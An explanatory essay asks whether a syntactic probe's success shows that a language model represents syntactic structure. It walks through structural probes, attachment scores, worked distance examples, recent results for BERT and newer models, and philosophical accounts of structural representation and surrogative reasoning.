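# Does a probe's success show that a neural network represents syntactic structure?

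## What is being claimed when a probe is said to find syntax?

Syntactic probing is a method for studying how language models handle grammar. A researcher runs sentences through a trained language model, records the numbers it computes internally for each word, and then trains a second, much smaller model, called a probe, to predict the sentences' grammatical structure from those numbers. When the probe's predictions are accurate, the researcher often concludes that the language model represents grammatical structure. Whether that follows depends partly on what "represents" means, and partly on facts about the language model that the probe's score does not measure.

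### From words to activations

A language model is a neural network, which consists of layers of simple numerical units joined by connections whose strengths change during training. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, describe how the standard design, the transformer, works. The model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and assigns each token a vector (a list of numbers). A token starts with the same vector wherever it occurs. Each layer then updates the vector by mixing in information from other tokens, giving more weight to those that matter in the context. After a few layers, "keys" has different vectors in a sentence about a cabinet and a sentence about a piano. A word's vector at a given layer is called its activation at that layer, or its "hidden state" in many papers. The network uses the last layer's activations to compute a probability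 for every token that might come next.

Training involves running the network on a very large amount of text and adjusting its connections to raise the probability it assigns to the actual next token. Nobody marks the subjects and verbs in this text. Some models, including BERT, which much of the probing literature studies, instead learn to fill in hidden words using the text on both sides. These models also produce an activation for every word at every layer.

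### Word order and hierarchy

A sentence reaches the network as a sequence, but linguists hold that it also has a structure that the sequence does not show. In "The keys to the cabinet are on the table", the verb is plural because it agrees with "keys", the main noun of the subject, even though the noun next to the verb is singular. Linzen, Dupoux and Goldberg (2016) turned this pattern into a test for neural networks in *Assessing the Ability of LSTMs to Learn Syntax-Sensitive Dependencies*. In what is still the standard example, the network is given "The keys to the cabinet" and the test is whether it assigns a higher probability to "are" or "is". Ambiguity is another sign of hidden structure. *Schrödinger's Tree* (Kulmizev and Nivre, 2021) points out that the same string of words, "she saw the man with the telescope", has two structures, one in which she has the telescope and one in which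 the man does.

A dependency tree is one way of writing such a structure down. Every word except one, the root, links to exactly one other word, its head. For the first six words of the example, on one common analysis, the links are these:

| Word | Head | Links from "are" in the tree | Places from "are" in word order |
|---|---|---|---|
| The | keys | 2 | 5 |
| keys | are | 1 | 4 |
| to | keys | 2 | 3 |
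| the | cabinet | 4 | 2 |
| cabinet | to | 3 | 1 |
| are | (root) | 0 | 0 |

In word order "cabinet" is the verb's neighbour and "keys" stands four places off. In the tree "keys" is one link away and "cabinet" three. A rule that follows the tree and a rule that follows the nearest noun therefore give different verbs here. (Other schools of linguistics draw some of the links differently.)

Most sentences do not distinguish the two rules so clearly, which is one reason to look inside a network as well as at its output. Linzen and colleagues trained a network on only the nouns of each sentence, in order, and it still predicted the right verb form about 95% of the time. A network can therefore produce good grammar by a fairly crude method.

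### What a probe does

The simplest probes predict a property of one word or phrase. Millière and Buckner use the example of whether a sentence's subject is singular or plural. The researcher collects sentences labelled with the right answers, runs them through the language model and stores the activations from one layer. The researcher then trains the probe on these activations, leaving the language model unchanged. The probe can be just a weighted sum of the numbers in the activation, with a cut-off between "singular" and "plural", and training adjusts the weights so that the probe's predictions match the labels as often as possible. Finally, the researcher scores the probe on sentences that weren't used to train it, because a high score on the training sentences might mean only that the probe had memorised them.

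Probing for whole trees requires a treebank, a collection of sentences with their dependency trees. In *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models*, Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues (2025) started with an English treebank of 16,622 hand-annotated sentences. They dropped unsuitable sentences, then used 11,827 to train their probes, 1,851 for validation (checking the set-up along the way) and 1,869 for testing. The best-known probe of this kind is the structural probe, which Hewitt and Manning (2019) introduced in *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*. It is a linear probe used to recover the distances between words in the tree from the distances between their activations.

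The usual score is the undirected unlabelled attachment score (UUAS), which is the share of a tree's links that the probe recovers, ignoring their direction and type. All links count equally. In the six-word example, a probe that joined "are" to "cabinet" instead of "keys" but got everything else right would score 80% (four links out of five), even though it missed the one link that determines the verb's form.

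### Two senses of "representation"

Hewitt and Manning concluded from their results that "entire syntax trees are embedded implicitly in deep models' vector geometry". Six years later, Diego-Simón and colleagues went further, writing that activations "explicitly represent the syntactic structures long theorized by linguists", in a paper that also reports that probes favour links between nearby words and do badly on deeply nested structure. Researchers sometimes move directly from a probe's score to a claim about the model. Kulmizev and Nivre, describing the usual method, write that high accuracy allows one to call a property "decodable from h, i.e. that M learns it", where h is an activation and M the model. Much of the dispute is about whether decoding a property from activations shows that the model has learned it.

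Some people who build probes have been more careful. In *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes*, a blog post on the method, Hewitt (2019) starts by asking whether a model has learned something. He concedes that a probe lets him answer only a "proxy question", whether the model encodes it in a form that this probe can extract, which leaves his original question open.

Part of the problem is that machine learning has a loose sense of "representation". Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) note in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* that any intermediate pattern of activation is a representation in this sense, whether or not it has a specific function of carrying information. Yetman (2025) objects in *Representation in large language models* that a term covering nearly every causal step between input and output no longer picks out anything useful.

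Philosophers and cognitive scientists usually require more of a representation. It must have a vehicle, the internal state that does the representing, and a target, the thing represented, and the pairing must help explain what the system does. In an example Yetman takes from the philosopher Nicholas Shea, a squirrel reaches a bird feeder by many routes and under many conditions. If the squirrel has an internal stand-in for the feeder's location, one explanation covers all these cases. Otherwise, each route needs its own explanation in terms of nerves and muscles.

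Most accounts also require that a representation can be wrong. Suppose flies trigger a certain state in a frog's brain, and occasionally a bee does too. If the state represents whatever causes it, then it represents "fly or bee" and is never wrong. Millière and Buckner argue that this leaves no difference between a representation and a mere effect. Accounts differ on how to include this requirement. Yetman gives four conditions that together suffice for representation, and none of them mentions error. Harding's *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (2023) is an early attempt to turn philosophical conditions for representation into tests that use probes.

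### The inference and the four claims

Set out in steps, the disputed inference runs roughly as follows.

1. A probe recovers the dependency trees of held-out sentences from a language model's activations with high accuracy.
2. It could not do so unless the activations carried information about those trees.
3. If a network's activations carry information about a sentence's tree, the network represents the sentence as having that tree.
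4. So the language model represents the syntactic structure of sentences.

The first step is an experimental result. The second is safe if "information" means only a statistical connection, but it would then also hold if the activations recorded which words occurred in which order and the probe itself had learned how trees go with words. The third step depends on which sense of "representation" is meant. In the loose sense, it is true more or less by definition, and the conclusion adds nothing to the second step. In the demanding sense, the conclusion would be a real discovery, but the third step would need support beyond the probe's score. In *Probing Classifiers*, a critical review of the method, Belinkov (2021) makes the related complaint that early work largely assumed that the model uses what the probe discovers.

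It helps to pull apart four claims, each stronger than the one before.

1. The structure is decodable: some probe can recover the tree from the activations.
2. The activations share the structure: relations among the activations themselves, such as the distances between them, line up with relations between words in the tree.
3. The network uses the shared structure: its later processing responds to those relations, and its choice of words depends on them.
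4. The network represents the sentence as having the structure: its internal states have the sentence's tree as their target and are in error when they get the tree wrong.

Decodability is a weak requirement. A parser, a program that assigns trees to sentences, can decode syntax from plain text, yet nobody infers that the text represents its own tree. Information can also be decoded from a source that doesn't share its structure. A patient reader could draw a map of a city from an alphabetical list of its street corners, even though the list isn't laid out like the city.

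A network can also share structure with a syntax tree without using that structure. Yetman imagines someone who can use a map of Toronto only to soak up spilled milk. The map still matches the streets, but the match plays no part in how the person uses it. Even a network that uses the shared structure may not represent the tree. Suppose the network responds to distances between activations, but training has shaped those distances to track which words tend to affect one another, a relation that happens to agree with the tree in most sentences. When "cabinet" ends up close to the verb, the distances may accurately reflect that looser relation. We can say they misrepresent the tree only if we have a reason to think the tree is what they are supposed to represent.

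### Errors and predictions

Suppose a network continues "The keys to the cabinet" with "is". If the fourth claim is true, one possible explanation is that the network's internal states represented "cabinet" as the subject. Researchers could test this by correcting the internal state, which should also correct the verb. If only the first claim is true, a probe might well recover the right tree from the activations even when the network gets the verb wrong. The mistake would then have some other source, perhaps a tendency to make the verb agree with the nearest noun, and inspecting the tree would not reveal it.

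Agarwal, Jian and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes*, tested whether probe scores predict how well a model handles grammar. They trained syntactic probes on 32 models with up to 8 billion parameters and compared the scores with the models' accuracy on BLiMP, a benchmark made of pairs of nearly identical sentences, only one of which is grammatical. A model passes a pair when it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability. Differences in structural-probe scores accounted for about 5% of the variation in accuracy across the models, and the relation was not statistically significant.

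Agarwal and colleagues then looked at single links, such as the one between subject and verb. On three of four difficult test sets, the probe's success at finding the crucial link agreed with the model's success on the pair in only 40 to 60% of cases for most of the models. Guessing by coin toss whether the model would pass would be right 50% of the time, so the probe was a poor predictor of where the models' grammar would fail. This does not show that the networks ignore the trees, because the team did not test the effect of altering activations, and the trees could matter in ways that these scores miss.

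### How common the claims are, and on what base

*The Grammar of Transformers* (Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda, 2026) reviews 337 articles on syntax in transformer language models, with a cut-off at the end of July 2025. Of the 147 studies that involve probing, 85% report recovering syntactic information from the activations. This figure is self-reported, and Graichen and colleagues acknowledge that successes get published more readily than failures. Only 19% of the articles use interventions, which change a network experimentally to see how its output changes. The other 81% only observe, and observation alone gives little support to the third claim, even if a paper's abstract is worded that strongly.

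The evidence base is also narrow. English is the only language in 69% of the articles, and 91% include it. BERT accounts for 30% of the results, and BERT and its variants together account for 58%. The four most studied models (BERT, GPT-2, RoBERTa and a multilingual BERT) all date from 2018 or 2019, and the large version of BERT has 340 million parameters, which is tiny by 2026 standards. Most of the work concerns parts of speech, agreement, word order and the kind of sentence structure that treebanks record, all of which are fairly easy to test with existing tools, especially in English. Phenomena where grammar and meaning interact, such as negation, ellipsis and the rules for what a pronoun can refer to, have received much less attention.

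The models also tend to do worse in those neglected areas. On BLiMP, Graichen and colleagues find median accuracies above 85% for every category of agreement and below 75% for the rules on pronouns and several other phenomena. Yet probing studies report success at nearly the same rate across phenomena. Graichen and colleagues take this mismatch as further evidence that successful probing does not by itself reliably show how good a model's syntactic representations are or whether the model uses them.

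## What does a structural probe measure?

Anyone who knows how many links separate each pair of words in a syntax tree can rebuild the tree, because the pairs one link apart are the ones joined directly. Hewitt and Manning therefore designed the structural probe to look for the tree in the distances between activations. In "The keys to the cabinet are on the table", for example, the vector for "are" should be closer to the vector for "keys" than to the vector for "cabinet".

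### The matrix B

A network has to keep a word's meaning, its position and much else in the same vector, so distances between whole activations are unlikely to follow the tree. The probe's job is to find the part of the vector where they do. It consists of a single matrix, B, which turns an activation h into a new vector Bh. Each number in Bh is a weighted sum of the numbers in h, and B holds the weights. The probe's distance between words i and j is then

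‖B(hᵢ − hⱼ)‖²

The probe subtracts one activation, hⱼ, from the other, hᵢ, multiplies the difference by the matrix B, and adds up the squares of the resulting numbers. The sum is the squared straight-line distance between Bhᵢ and Bhⱼ.

Training adjusts B to bring these squared distances as close as possible to the tree distances d(i, j). The loss, which measures how far off the probe is, comes to this for a sentence of n words:

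(1/n²) Σ |d(i, j) − ‖B(hᵢ − hⱼ)‖²|

The sum runs over all pairs of words. A pair that is four links apart in the tree but 2.5 apart according to the probe adds 1.5 to the sum. Long sentences have many more pairs than short ones, and dividing by n² keeps them from dominating training.

Fitting a probe to a single sentence would test nothing. Each activation in BERT-base, the smaller version of BERT, consists of 768 numbers. For a five-word sentence, there is almost always a matrix that maps the five activations to any five positions, including positions that fit a wrong tree. The test is demanding only because the same matrix B has to work for every sentence, including held-out ones. Even then, the distances match the tree only after applying B, which was fitted to a treebank. A good score doesn't show whether the network itself computes anything like B.

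### A worked example

In "The cat chases the mouse", the verb is the root, both nouns link to the verb, and each article links to its noun. Suppose B maps the five words' activations to the positions in the second column below. The remaining columns give the squared distances between those positions.

| Word | Position | The | cat | chases | the | mouse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The | (1, 1, 0, 0) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
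| cat | (1, 0, 0, 0) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| chases | (0, 0, 0, 0) | 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| the | (0, 0, 1, 1) | 4 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| mouse | (0, 0, 1, 0) | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

"The" and "the" differ by 1 in all four coordinates, so their squared distance is 4. The path between them in the tree runs through "cat", "chases" and "mouse", so it also has four links. The other nine pairs of words likewise have a squared distance equal to the number of links between them.

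This works because each link is a step of length 1 at right angles to all the others. By Pythagoras's theorem, the squared straight-line distance between the ends of a path equals the number of steps in it. *Visualizing and Measuring the Geometry of BERT* (2019) proves that every tree can be arranged this way, with n words needing n − 1 dimensions. The paper also notes that random directions in a space with many dimensions are nearly at right angles, so choosing directions at random roughly produces the arrangement.

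Plain distances don't have this property. At the positions in the table, the plain distance between "The" and "the" is 2, not 4. Plain distances would match this sentence's tree, which is a single chain, if the words were one unit apart on a straight line in the order "The", "cat", "chases", "mouse", "the". But once a word has three links, no arrangement works in any number of dimensions. In the earlier example, "keys" links to "The", "to" and "are". Each of these would have to lie 1 from "keys" and 2 from the other two. Two points that are each 1 from "keys" and 2 from each other must be on opposite sides of it. So "The" and "to" would both have to lie directly opposite "are", but then they would be at the same point instead of 2 apart.

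Hewitt and Manning chose squared distances because they worked better in practice, but left open why. *Probing BERT in Hyperbolic Spaces* (2021) instead uses a curved space. It argues that ordinary flat space models trees poorly, so probes that use it may underestimate how much syntax BERT encodes. This concern applies less to squared distances, which can fit any tree exactly given enough dimensions.

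### Depth, and who chases whom

Distances alone don't show which of two linked words is the head. Hewitt and Manning therefore use a second probe, which has its own matrix B and applies it to each word's vector instead of the difference between two vectors. They train it so that the squared length ‖Bhᵢ‖² matches the word's depth, the number of links between the word and the root. The deeper of two linked words is then the dependent. In the worked example, the squared lengths are 0 for the verb, 1 for the nouns and 2 for the articles, which are the correct depths. One set of positions gives both the distances and the depths in that example, but Hewitt and Manning train the two matrices separately in their experiments.

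Swapping the nouns gives "The mouse chases the cat". "Cat" is still one link from "chases" and two from "mouse", both nouns still have depth 1, and each article is still attached to its noun. If each article moves with its noun, every number in the table stays the same, and the same positions fit the new sentence. A structural probe and a depth probe could therefore both be perfect without showing who chases whom. Knowing the direction of the links wouldn't help either, since both nouns depend on the verb. The sentences differ in the type of the links, because the cat is the subject in one and the object in the other. The activations may well carry this information even though these distances and depths don't.

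### From distances to a score

A real probe's distances are never as neat as those in the table. To get a tree from them, Hewitt and Manning compute the minimum spanning tree, the set of links that connects all the words with the smallest total distance. One way to build it is to go through the pairs of words from closest to furthest, linking each pair unless a chain of links already joins them.

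Suppose the probe gives these distances for the cat sentence, and larger ones for all other pairs:

| Pair | Tree distance | Probe's distance |
|---|---|---|
| The, cat | 1 | 0.7 |
| the, mouse | 1 | 0.8 |
| mouse, chases | 1 | 0.9 |
| cat, chases | 1 | 1.4 |
| cat, mouse | 2 | 1.9 |

The first four pairs form the correct tree, so the UUAS is 100% even though every distance is slightly off. If the probe had placed "cat" and "mouse" 1.2 apart, the procedure would have joined the two nouns and left out the link between "cat" and the verb, and the UUAS would have been 75%.

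Only the order of the distances matters at this step, and the long ones mostly don't affect the result. Hewitt and Manning therefore also report a distance correlation, which compares the order of the predicted distances from each word with the order of the true ones. They average it over sentences of 5 to 50 words. A value of 1 means the two orders are identical.

### The results of 2019

Hewitt and Manning tested BERT and ELMo, a slightly older model built from recurrent networks, on newspaper sentences from the Penn Treebank. They also ran baselines that should contain some information useful for parsing but not be able to parse.

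| What supplies the distances | UUAS (%) | Distance correlation |
|---|---|---|
| A chain joining each word to the next | 48.9 | 0.58 |
| ELMo's word vectors, without context or position | 26.8 | 0.44 |
| The same vectors, each averaged with its neighbours' | 51.7 | 0.61 |
| The same vectors, passed through an untrained network | 59.8 | 0.73 |
| ELMo, layer 1 | 77.0 | 0.83 |
| BERT-base, layer 7 | 79.8 | 0.85 |
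| BERT-large, layer 15 | 82.5 | 0.86 |

Nearly half the links in these sentences join adjacent words, so the chain gets almost 49% without any analysis of the sentence. The untrained network is a more telling comparison. It has random connections and has learned nothing about English word order, yet a probe on its activations recovers almost 60% of the links. Hewitt and Manning found that its trees were mostly simple departures from the chain. BERT-large improves on that score by 22.7 points out of a possible 40.2, which is a fairer measure of what its training contributed than 82.5 out of 100. (Control tasks, which test whether a probe can learn arbitrary labels, are another way to separate the probe's contribution from the model's.)

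On layer 16 of BERT-large, the depth probe picked the right root in 90.1% of sentences. Even the baseline probe, which used ELMo's word vectors without any context, picked the right root in 54.3%, presumably because the root is usually a verb and a word's vector often shows whether it is a verb.

When Hewitt and Manning limited the number of dimensions in Bh, accuracy stopped improving beyond 64 or 128, although the activations have 768 dimensions in BERT-base and 1,024 in ELMo and BERT-large. They found this number surprisingly low. The theorem about trees makes it somewhat less surprising, since 64 dimensions are enough to represent the exact tree of any sentence of up to 65 words. But the theorem does not explain why the same 64 dimensions work for so many different sentences.

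### Adding the type of link

To tell "The cat chases the mouse" from "The mouse chases the cat", a probe would need to recover the type of each link as well as its presence. Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues (2024), in *A polar coordinate system represents syntax in large language models*, propose that a link's type corresponds to the direction from one word's vector to the other's. To test this, they built the Polar Probe, which is again a single matrix but has a second term in its loss that compares pairs of links. Each link has a vector, which is the difference between its two words' vectors after multiplication by B. Training pushes the vectors of two subject links to point the same way, and the vectors of a subject link and an object link to be at right angles.

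Once the matrix is trained, Diego-Simón and colleagues combine the vectors of all training links of a given type into a prototype for that type. A new link gets the type of the prototype it lines up with best. The first word is the head if the link points the same way as the prototype, and the second word is the head if it points the opposite way. In the worked example, this reserves the first axis for subjects and the third for objects in every sentence. The cat is the chaser when "cat" sits at (1, 0, 0, 0), and in the reversed sentence "mouse" has to sit there.

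The two parts of the loss conflict. An exact match of squared distances requires every link to be at right angles to every other, but minimizing the Polar Probe's second term requires the two article links to be parallel. If both articles lie one step from their nouns along the second axis, "the" moves to (0, 1, 1, 0), and its squared distance from "The" falls from 4 to 2. The tree can still be recovered, because its four links are still the shortest distances. "The big red dog" is harder, because both adjectives have the same type of link to "dog" and would land on the same point. No matrix can satisfy both requirements perfectly, so only experiments can show how well a compromise works.

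Diego-Simón and colleagues report that the Polar Probe's UUAS matches the structural probe's. They measured how well directions separate the types of link using AUC, which here is the probability that two links of the same type are better aligned than two links of different types. Guessing gives 50%. The Polar Probe reached 95%, the structural probe 74%, and the raw activations, without a probe, 80%. The Polar Probe did no better than chance on an untrained language model. Its best results came with 128 dimensions, much as for the structural probe.

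The 80% for raw activations suggests that some of the success is easy to achieve. Diego-Simón and colleagues think this is because nouns cluster with nouns and verbs with verbs, which partly reveals the type of link between two words. A link between "the" and a noun, for example, is almost always an article link. But word classes don't help with "cat" and "mouse", since both are nouns linked to the same verb, so a probe that separates subjects from objects there is detecting more than word class.

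A stricter score, the labelled attachment score, counts a link only if its presence, direction and type are all correct. On the English Web Treebank, the Polar Probe scored 70.2% with BERT-large, compared with 62.9% with Llama-2-7B and 60.6% with Mistral-7B, which are both larger and more recent models.

### Scores for newer models

The same pattern shows up in UUAS. Vigneaux, Kennedy and colleagues (2026), in *Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance*, trained 64-dimensional structural probes on the Penn Treebank and report each model's best layer on the development sentences:

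| Model | UUAS (%) |
|---|---|
| BERT-base | 81.5 |
| DeBERTa-v3-base | 78.8 |
| GPT-J-6B | 78.3 |
| GPT-2-base | 77.6 |
| ModernBERT-base | 76.2 |
| RoBERTa variant trained on shuffled sentences | 9.3 |

GPT-J has 6 billion parameters but scores about three points below BERT-base. In GPT models, a word's activation can draw only on the words before it, whereas BERT uses the words on both sides. This difference may contribute to the gap, but using both sides doesn't guarantee a high score, since ModernBERT also does so and has the lowest score of the five ordinary models. The shuffled model learned from sentences whose words were in random order, and the probe could extract almost no trees from it, so training on text without word order is not enough to produce a good score.

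These scores and the Polar Probe's show that a larger model does not always get a higher score. Researchers can run probes only on models whose activations they can access, which excludes the leading closed models.

In newer open models, the probe's distances depend on more than the number of links between words. Chen and Chin (2026), in *Probing LLMs for Syntactic Structure Beyond Universal Dependencies*, trained structural probes on 13 models from the Gemma-3, Llama-3, Mistral and Qwen families, with 1 to 27 billion parameters. They compared questions such as "What did she think he ate?" and "What did she see him eat?". A single link joins "he" to "ate" in the first question and "him" to "eat" in the second, but in all 13 models, at a majority of layers, the distance was shorter on average for pairs like "he" and "ate".

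The score also depends on which layer is probed. When Agarwal and colleagues probed 32 models layer by layer, scores typically peaked in the middle layers, and for most models in the first half. A version of T5 with 3 billion parameters scored low in most layers but above 70% in its best one. A published UUAS is nearly always the best layer's score, so it shows only that the tree is recoverable from at least one layer.

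UUAS gives every link the same weight, so the most common types affect the score most. Vigneaux and colleagues count 47,332 links in the Penn Treebank's test sentences. About 41% of them belong to four types: links from articles and similar words to nouns, from prepositions to the words they modify, from nouns to the prepositions that govern them, and from nouns to other nouns that they modify. Subject links make up about 9%. A probe that missed every subject link and got everything else right would score about 91%, higher than any model in either table.

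A probe can also recover flawed trees that are more informative about agreement than a better average score would be. Hewitt's *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes* shows the trees that a probe on BERT-large recovers for sentences with more and more plural nouns between a singular subject and its verb. The trees contain mistakes that no parser would make, such as attaching "the" to a verb, but the subject and verb stay close together in every tree.

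### The same matrix, trained as a parser

In the worked example, a probe could get every link right while getting every distance wrong, which raises the question of why one would train it on distances. *A Tale of a Probe and a Parser* (Hall Maudslay, Valvoda and colleagues, 2020) tested this by keeping the matrix B and the distance formula and changing only the loss, to one that had long been standard for parsers.

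The parser's loss is the total of the probe's distances along the links of the correct tree, minus the same total for the minimum spanning tree. In the example where "cat" and "mouse" came out 1.2 apart, the correct tree totals 0.7 + 0.8 + 0.9 + 1.4 = 3.8. The minimum spanning tree uses the link between the nouns and totals 3.6, so the loss is 0.2. The loss falls to zero once the correct tree is the shortest. The sizes of the other distances don't matter. A matrix can therefore reach zero loss by placing linked words near each other and all other words far apart, whereas the structural probe also has to place words four links apart farther from each other than words three links apart.

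Hall Maudslay and colleagues compared the structural probe with a parser on the last layer of multilingual BERT in nine languages. The parser had the higher UUAS in seven of them, including English, where it scored 11.1 points higher. The structural probe had the higher distance correlation in all nine. When they recomputed the distances for both by counting links in the predicted trees, the gap in correlation nearly disappeared, with the parser's correlation higher by an average of 0.0006.

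Changing the loss raised the score by eleven points, which is a large gain given that the activations and the number of adjustable weights stayed the same. A UUAS of 80% therefore doesn't measure how much syntax a model represents, since another probe of the same size may recover more. One reviewer objected that the parser's loss has trees built into it, so the parser can't show whether the activations already contained them. Hall Maudslay and colleagues reply that the structural probe learns from the same trees, only converted into distances. The reply seems right as far as it goes, since both probes are trained on linguists' trees and both have to be judged on held-out sentences.

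Hall Maudslay and colleagues tentatively recommend UUAS as the metric, mainly because parsing researchers understand it well and nobody has made the case for distance correlation. Hewitt and Manning do offer the beginnings of a case. They accept that a more powerful probe would parse better, but say they are testing a much stricter hypothesis, that the distance between every pair of words is a property of the vector space. The better metric therefore depends on the claim one wants to support. If the claim is only that the links can be decoded, UUAS is the natural measure and the parser is the better tool. Distance correlation is more relevant to the claim that activations share the structure of the tree, because that claim concerns all pairs of words. A probe that placed linked words near each other and all other pairs far apart could have a perfect UUAS without distinguishing words two links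 apart from words ten links apart.

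## What are structural representation and surrogative reasoning?

If the distances between a language model's activations match the distances in a sentence's tree, a researcher can learn about the tree by measuring the activations. Philosophers call this surrogative reasoning, an expression Chris Swoyer introduced in 1991 for drawing conclusions about one thing by examining another that stands in for it. *Representation, Interpretation, and Surrogative Reasoning* (Contessa, 2007) illustrates it with a map of the London Underground. A traveller sees that a coloured line joins "Holborn" to "Bethnal Green" on the map and concludes that a direct train runs between the two stations.

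According to Swoyer, this works because the map and the network share a structure. He calls a representation structural when it depends on such a shared structure. He applied the idea to maps, measurement, the reduction of numbers to sets, theories that build a sentence's meaning from the meanings of its parts, and several kinds of mental representation.

In measurement, numbers stand in for physical objects. Someone who has measured two planks at 3 and 4 metres can add the numbers and conclude, without moving the planks, that they will span 7 metres when laid end to end. This works because adding the numbers corresponds to laying the planks end to end.

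Callender and Cohen, two philosophers of science, hold that a salt shaker can represent Madagascar if someone stipulates that it does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Representation* (2016) points out that this stipulation doesn't explain how anyone could learn about Madagascar from the shaker. Suppose the pepper mill also stands for Mozambique, and "to the right of" stands for "to the east of". A diner who sees the shaker to the right of the mill can then infer that Madagascar is east of Mozambique. This conclusion depends on a relation between the two objects, and it is reliable only to the extent that the relation matches the geography.

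### Relations that carry over and relations that carry back

In mathematics, a structure is usually defined as a set of objects together with some relations among them. Each relation is treated only as a list of which objects are related to which, and everything else about the objects is ignored.

Let f be a map that assigns each object in the target an object in the vehicle. Let R be a relation in the target and R* the relation in the vehicle that goes with it. Then:

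- f preserves R if, whenever R(a, b) holds in the target, R*(f(a), f(b)) holds in the vehicle.
- f counter-preserves R if, whenever R*(f(a), f(b)) holds in the vehicle, R(a, b) holds in the target.

A preserved relation carries over from target to vehicle, and a counter-preserved relation carries back. Suppose someone measures three rods to the nearest centimetre:

| Rod | Actual length (cm) | Recorded number |
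|---|---|---|
| a | 30.2 | 30 |
| b | 30.4 | 30 |
| c | 35.0 | 35 |

Here f assigns each rod its recorded number, R is "is longer than" and R* is "is greater than". Whenever one rod's number is greater than another's, the first rod is longer, so f counter-preserves R. Since c's number, 35, is greater than a's, 30, we can safely conclude that c is longer than a. But f doesn't preserve R, because b is longer than a but their numbers are equal. Anyone who concluded from the equal numbers that a and b are equally long would be wrong.

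If a map preserves a relation but doesn't counter-preserve it, we can draw only negative conclusions about that relation. For example, we can pair "is at least as long as" between rods with "is at least as great as" between their numbers. The map preserves this relation because rounding never reverses the order of two lengths. It doesn't counter-preserve it, because a's number is at least as great as b's although a is shorter than b. We can still conclude that a is not at least as long as c, because otherwise a's number would be at least 35, and it is 30.

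Swoyer allowed for such uneven matches. His general notion, the Δ/Ψ-morphism, has two lists of relations. Those in Δ must carry over, and those in Ψ must carry back. This is much weaker than isomorphism, which pairs the objects one to one and requires every relation to carry both ways. The rod measurements are not an isomorphism, since two rods share a number, but they are still useful. The Underground map leaves out how far apart stations are, but it still shows which ones have direct trains between them.

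An out-of-date map shows why the direction matters. Contessa compares today's Underground map with one from the 1930s, which shows no line joining Euston to Oxford Circus. The Victoria line now runs directly between them, so the relation "has a direct train to" no longer carries over from the network to the old map. If all the old services still ran, the relation would still carry over from the map to the network, and a traveller could trust the lines on the map. Contessa observes that a knowledgeable user won't infer from a missing line that there is no direct train.

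### What the vectors show about a sentence

For a structural probe, the target is the dependency tree, its objects are the words, and f assigns each word its activation after multiplication by B. In the worked example "The cat chases the mouse", the positions fitted both the distances and the depths exactly. They support these conclusions:

| Relation among the vectors | Relation among the words | Conclusion |
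|---|---|---|
| Squared distance is 1 | Are linked | "cat" and "chases" are linked |
| Squared distance is more than 1 | Are not linked | "cat" and "mouse" are not linked |
| Squared length is 0 | Is the root | "chases" is the root |
| Of two linked words, has the shorter vector | Is the head | "cat" is the head of "The" |

The table has no row for "is the subject of" because no relation defined only by distances and lengths can match it. Swapping the two nouns along with their articles changes none of these numbers, so any such relation that holds between "cat" and "chases" must also hold between "mouse" and "chases", even though only "cat" is the subject. To recover the subject relation, a researcher has to use another property of the vectors, as the Polar Probe does with their directions.

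Anyone who can see the sentence can infer from the word order that the cat is the subject, because English normally puts the subject before the verb. This inference does not use the distances, and a reader who had only the distances and lengths could not make it.

With a real probe, even the conclusions in the table can be wrong. The researcher concludes that two words are linked if the minimum spanning tree joins their vectors. For a sentence of n words, this tree has n − 1 links, as does the correct tree, so the UUAS is both the share of the correct links that appear among the vectors and the share of the links among the vectors that are correct. BERT-large's UUAS is 82.5%, so a researcher who concludes that two words are linked is right a little more than four times in five.

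Strictly defined, preservation and counter-preservation allow no exceptions, so "is linked to" meets neither condition across a whole treebank. It seems reasonable to relax the definitions and require a match for only most links. But whether activations share the tree's structure then becomes a matter of degree, and someone has to decide how much agreement is enough.

### Reasoning needs a reasoner

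In the Underground example, the traveller does the reasoning. She looks at the map, draws the conclusion and catches the train. With a probe, the researcher does the reasoning, by measuring the distances and concluding that "cat" is linked to "chases". The network produced the activations but has no part in either step.

A successful probe lets a researcher use the activations as a surrogate for syntactic structure. Whether the network also uses them that way is a separate question, and the claim that the model represents syntax depends on the answer.

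Philosophers of science have included the user in their accounts of representation. Suárez's *An Inferential Conception of Scientific Representation* (2004) proposes two conditions that anything must meet to represent a target in science. First, it must have representational force, the capacity to lead a competent and informed user to think of the target. A spiral staircase might lead one user to think of a spring and another to think of DNA, depending on how people intend to use it. Second, it must allow such users to draw specific inferences about the target that they could not draw equally well from an arbitrary sign.

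Suárez illustrates what the condition on inference adds with two pens on a sheet of paper. If the pens represent ships and the paper represents the sea, one can move the pens to work out that the ships' paths may cross and the ships may collide. One could just as legitimately stipulate that the pens represent the sea and the paper represents the ships, but nobody could infer a collision from that.

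The two conditions give different results for activations. The inference condition depends on the vehicle's internal structure, and Suárez says explicitly that nobody needs to draw the inferences. BERT's activations arguably met this condition before anyone had trained a probe. Representational force, however, depends on the intentions and practices of users. The activations had none with respect to dependency trees until researchers began using them to study those trees. On this account, BERT could begin to represent syntax without itself changing. That may be right for a scientific instrument, but it can't explain how the network chooses between "is" and "are". And because Suárez offers his conditions only as necessary, meeting both would still not guarantee representation.

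Contessa wants conditions that are sufficient as well. He compares the Underground's logo with its map. Both denote the network, but only the map lets a user work out how to get from Holborn to Finsbury Park. He argues that this is because the user interprets the map in terms of the network, taking each circle or tab to denote one station and each relevant relation on the map to denote a relation on the network. This interpretation supplies rules of inference. If "joined by a light blue line" denotes "connected by Victoria line trains", the user may infer that Victoria line trains connect two stations when a light blue line joins their symbols.

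Contessa calls an inference valid if it follows these rules, and sound if its conclusion is also true. One can validly infer from the 1930s map that no direct train runs from Euston to Oxford Circus, but the inference is unsound today. On his account, a vehicle misrepresents its target to the extent that valid inferences from it are unsound.

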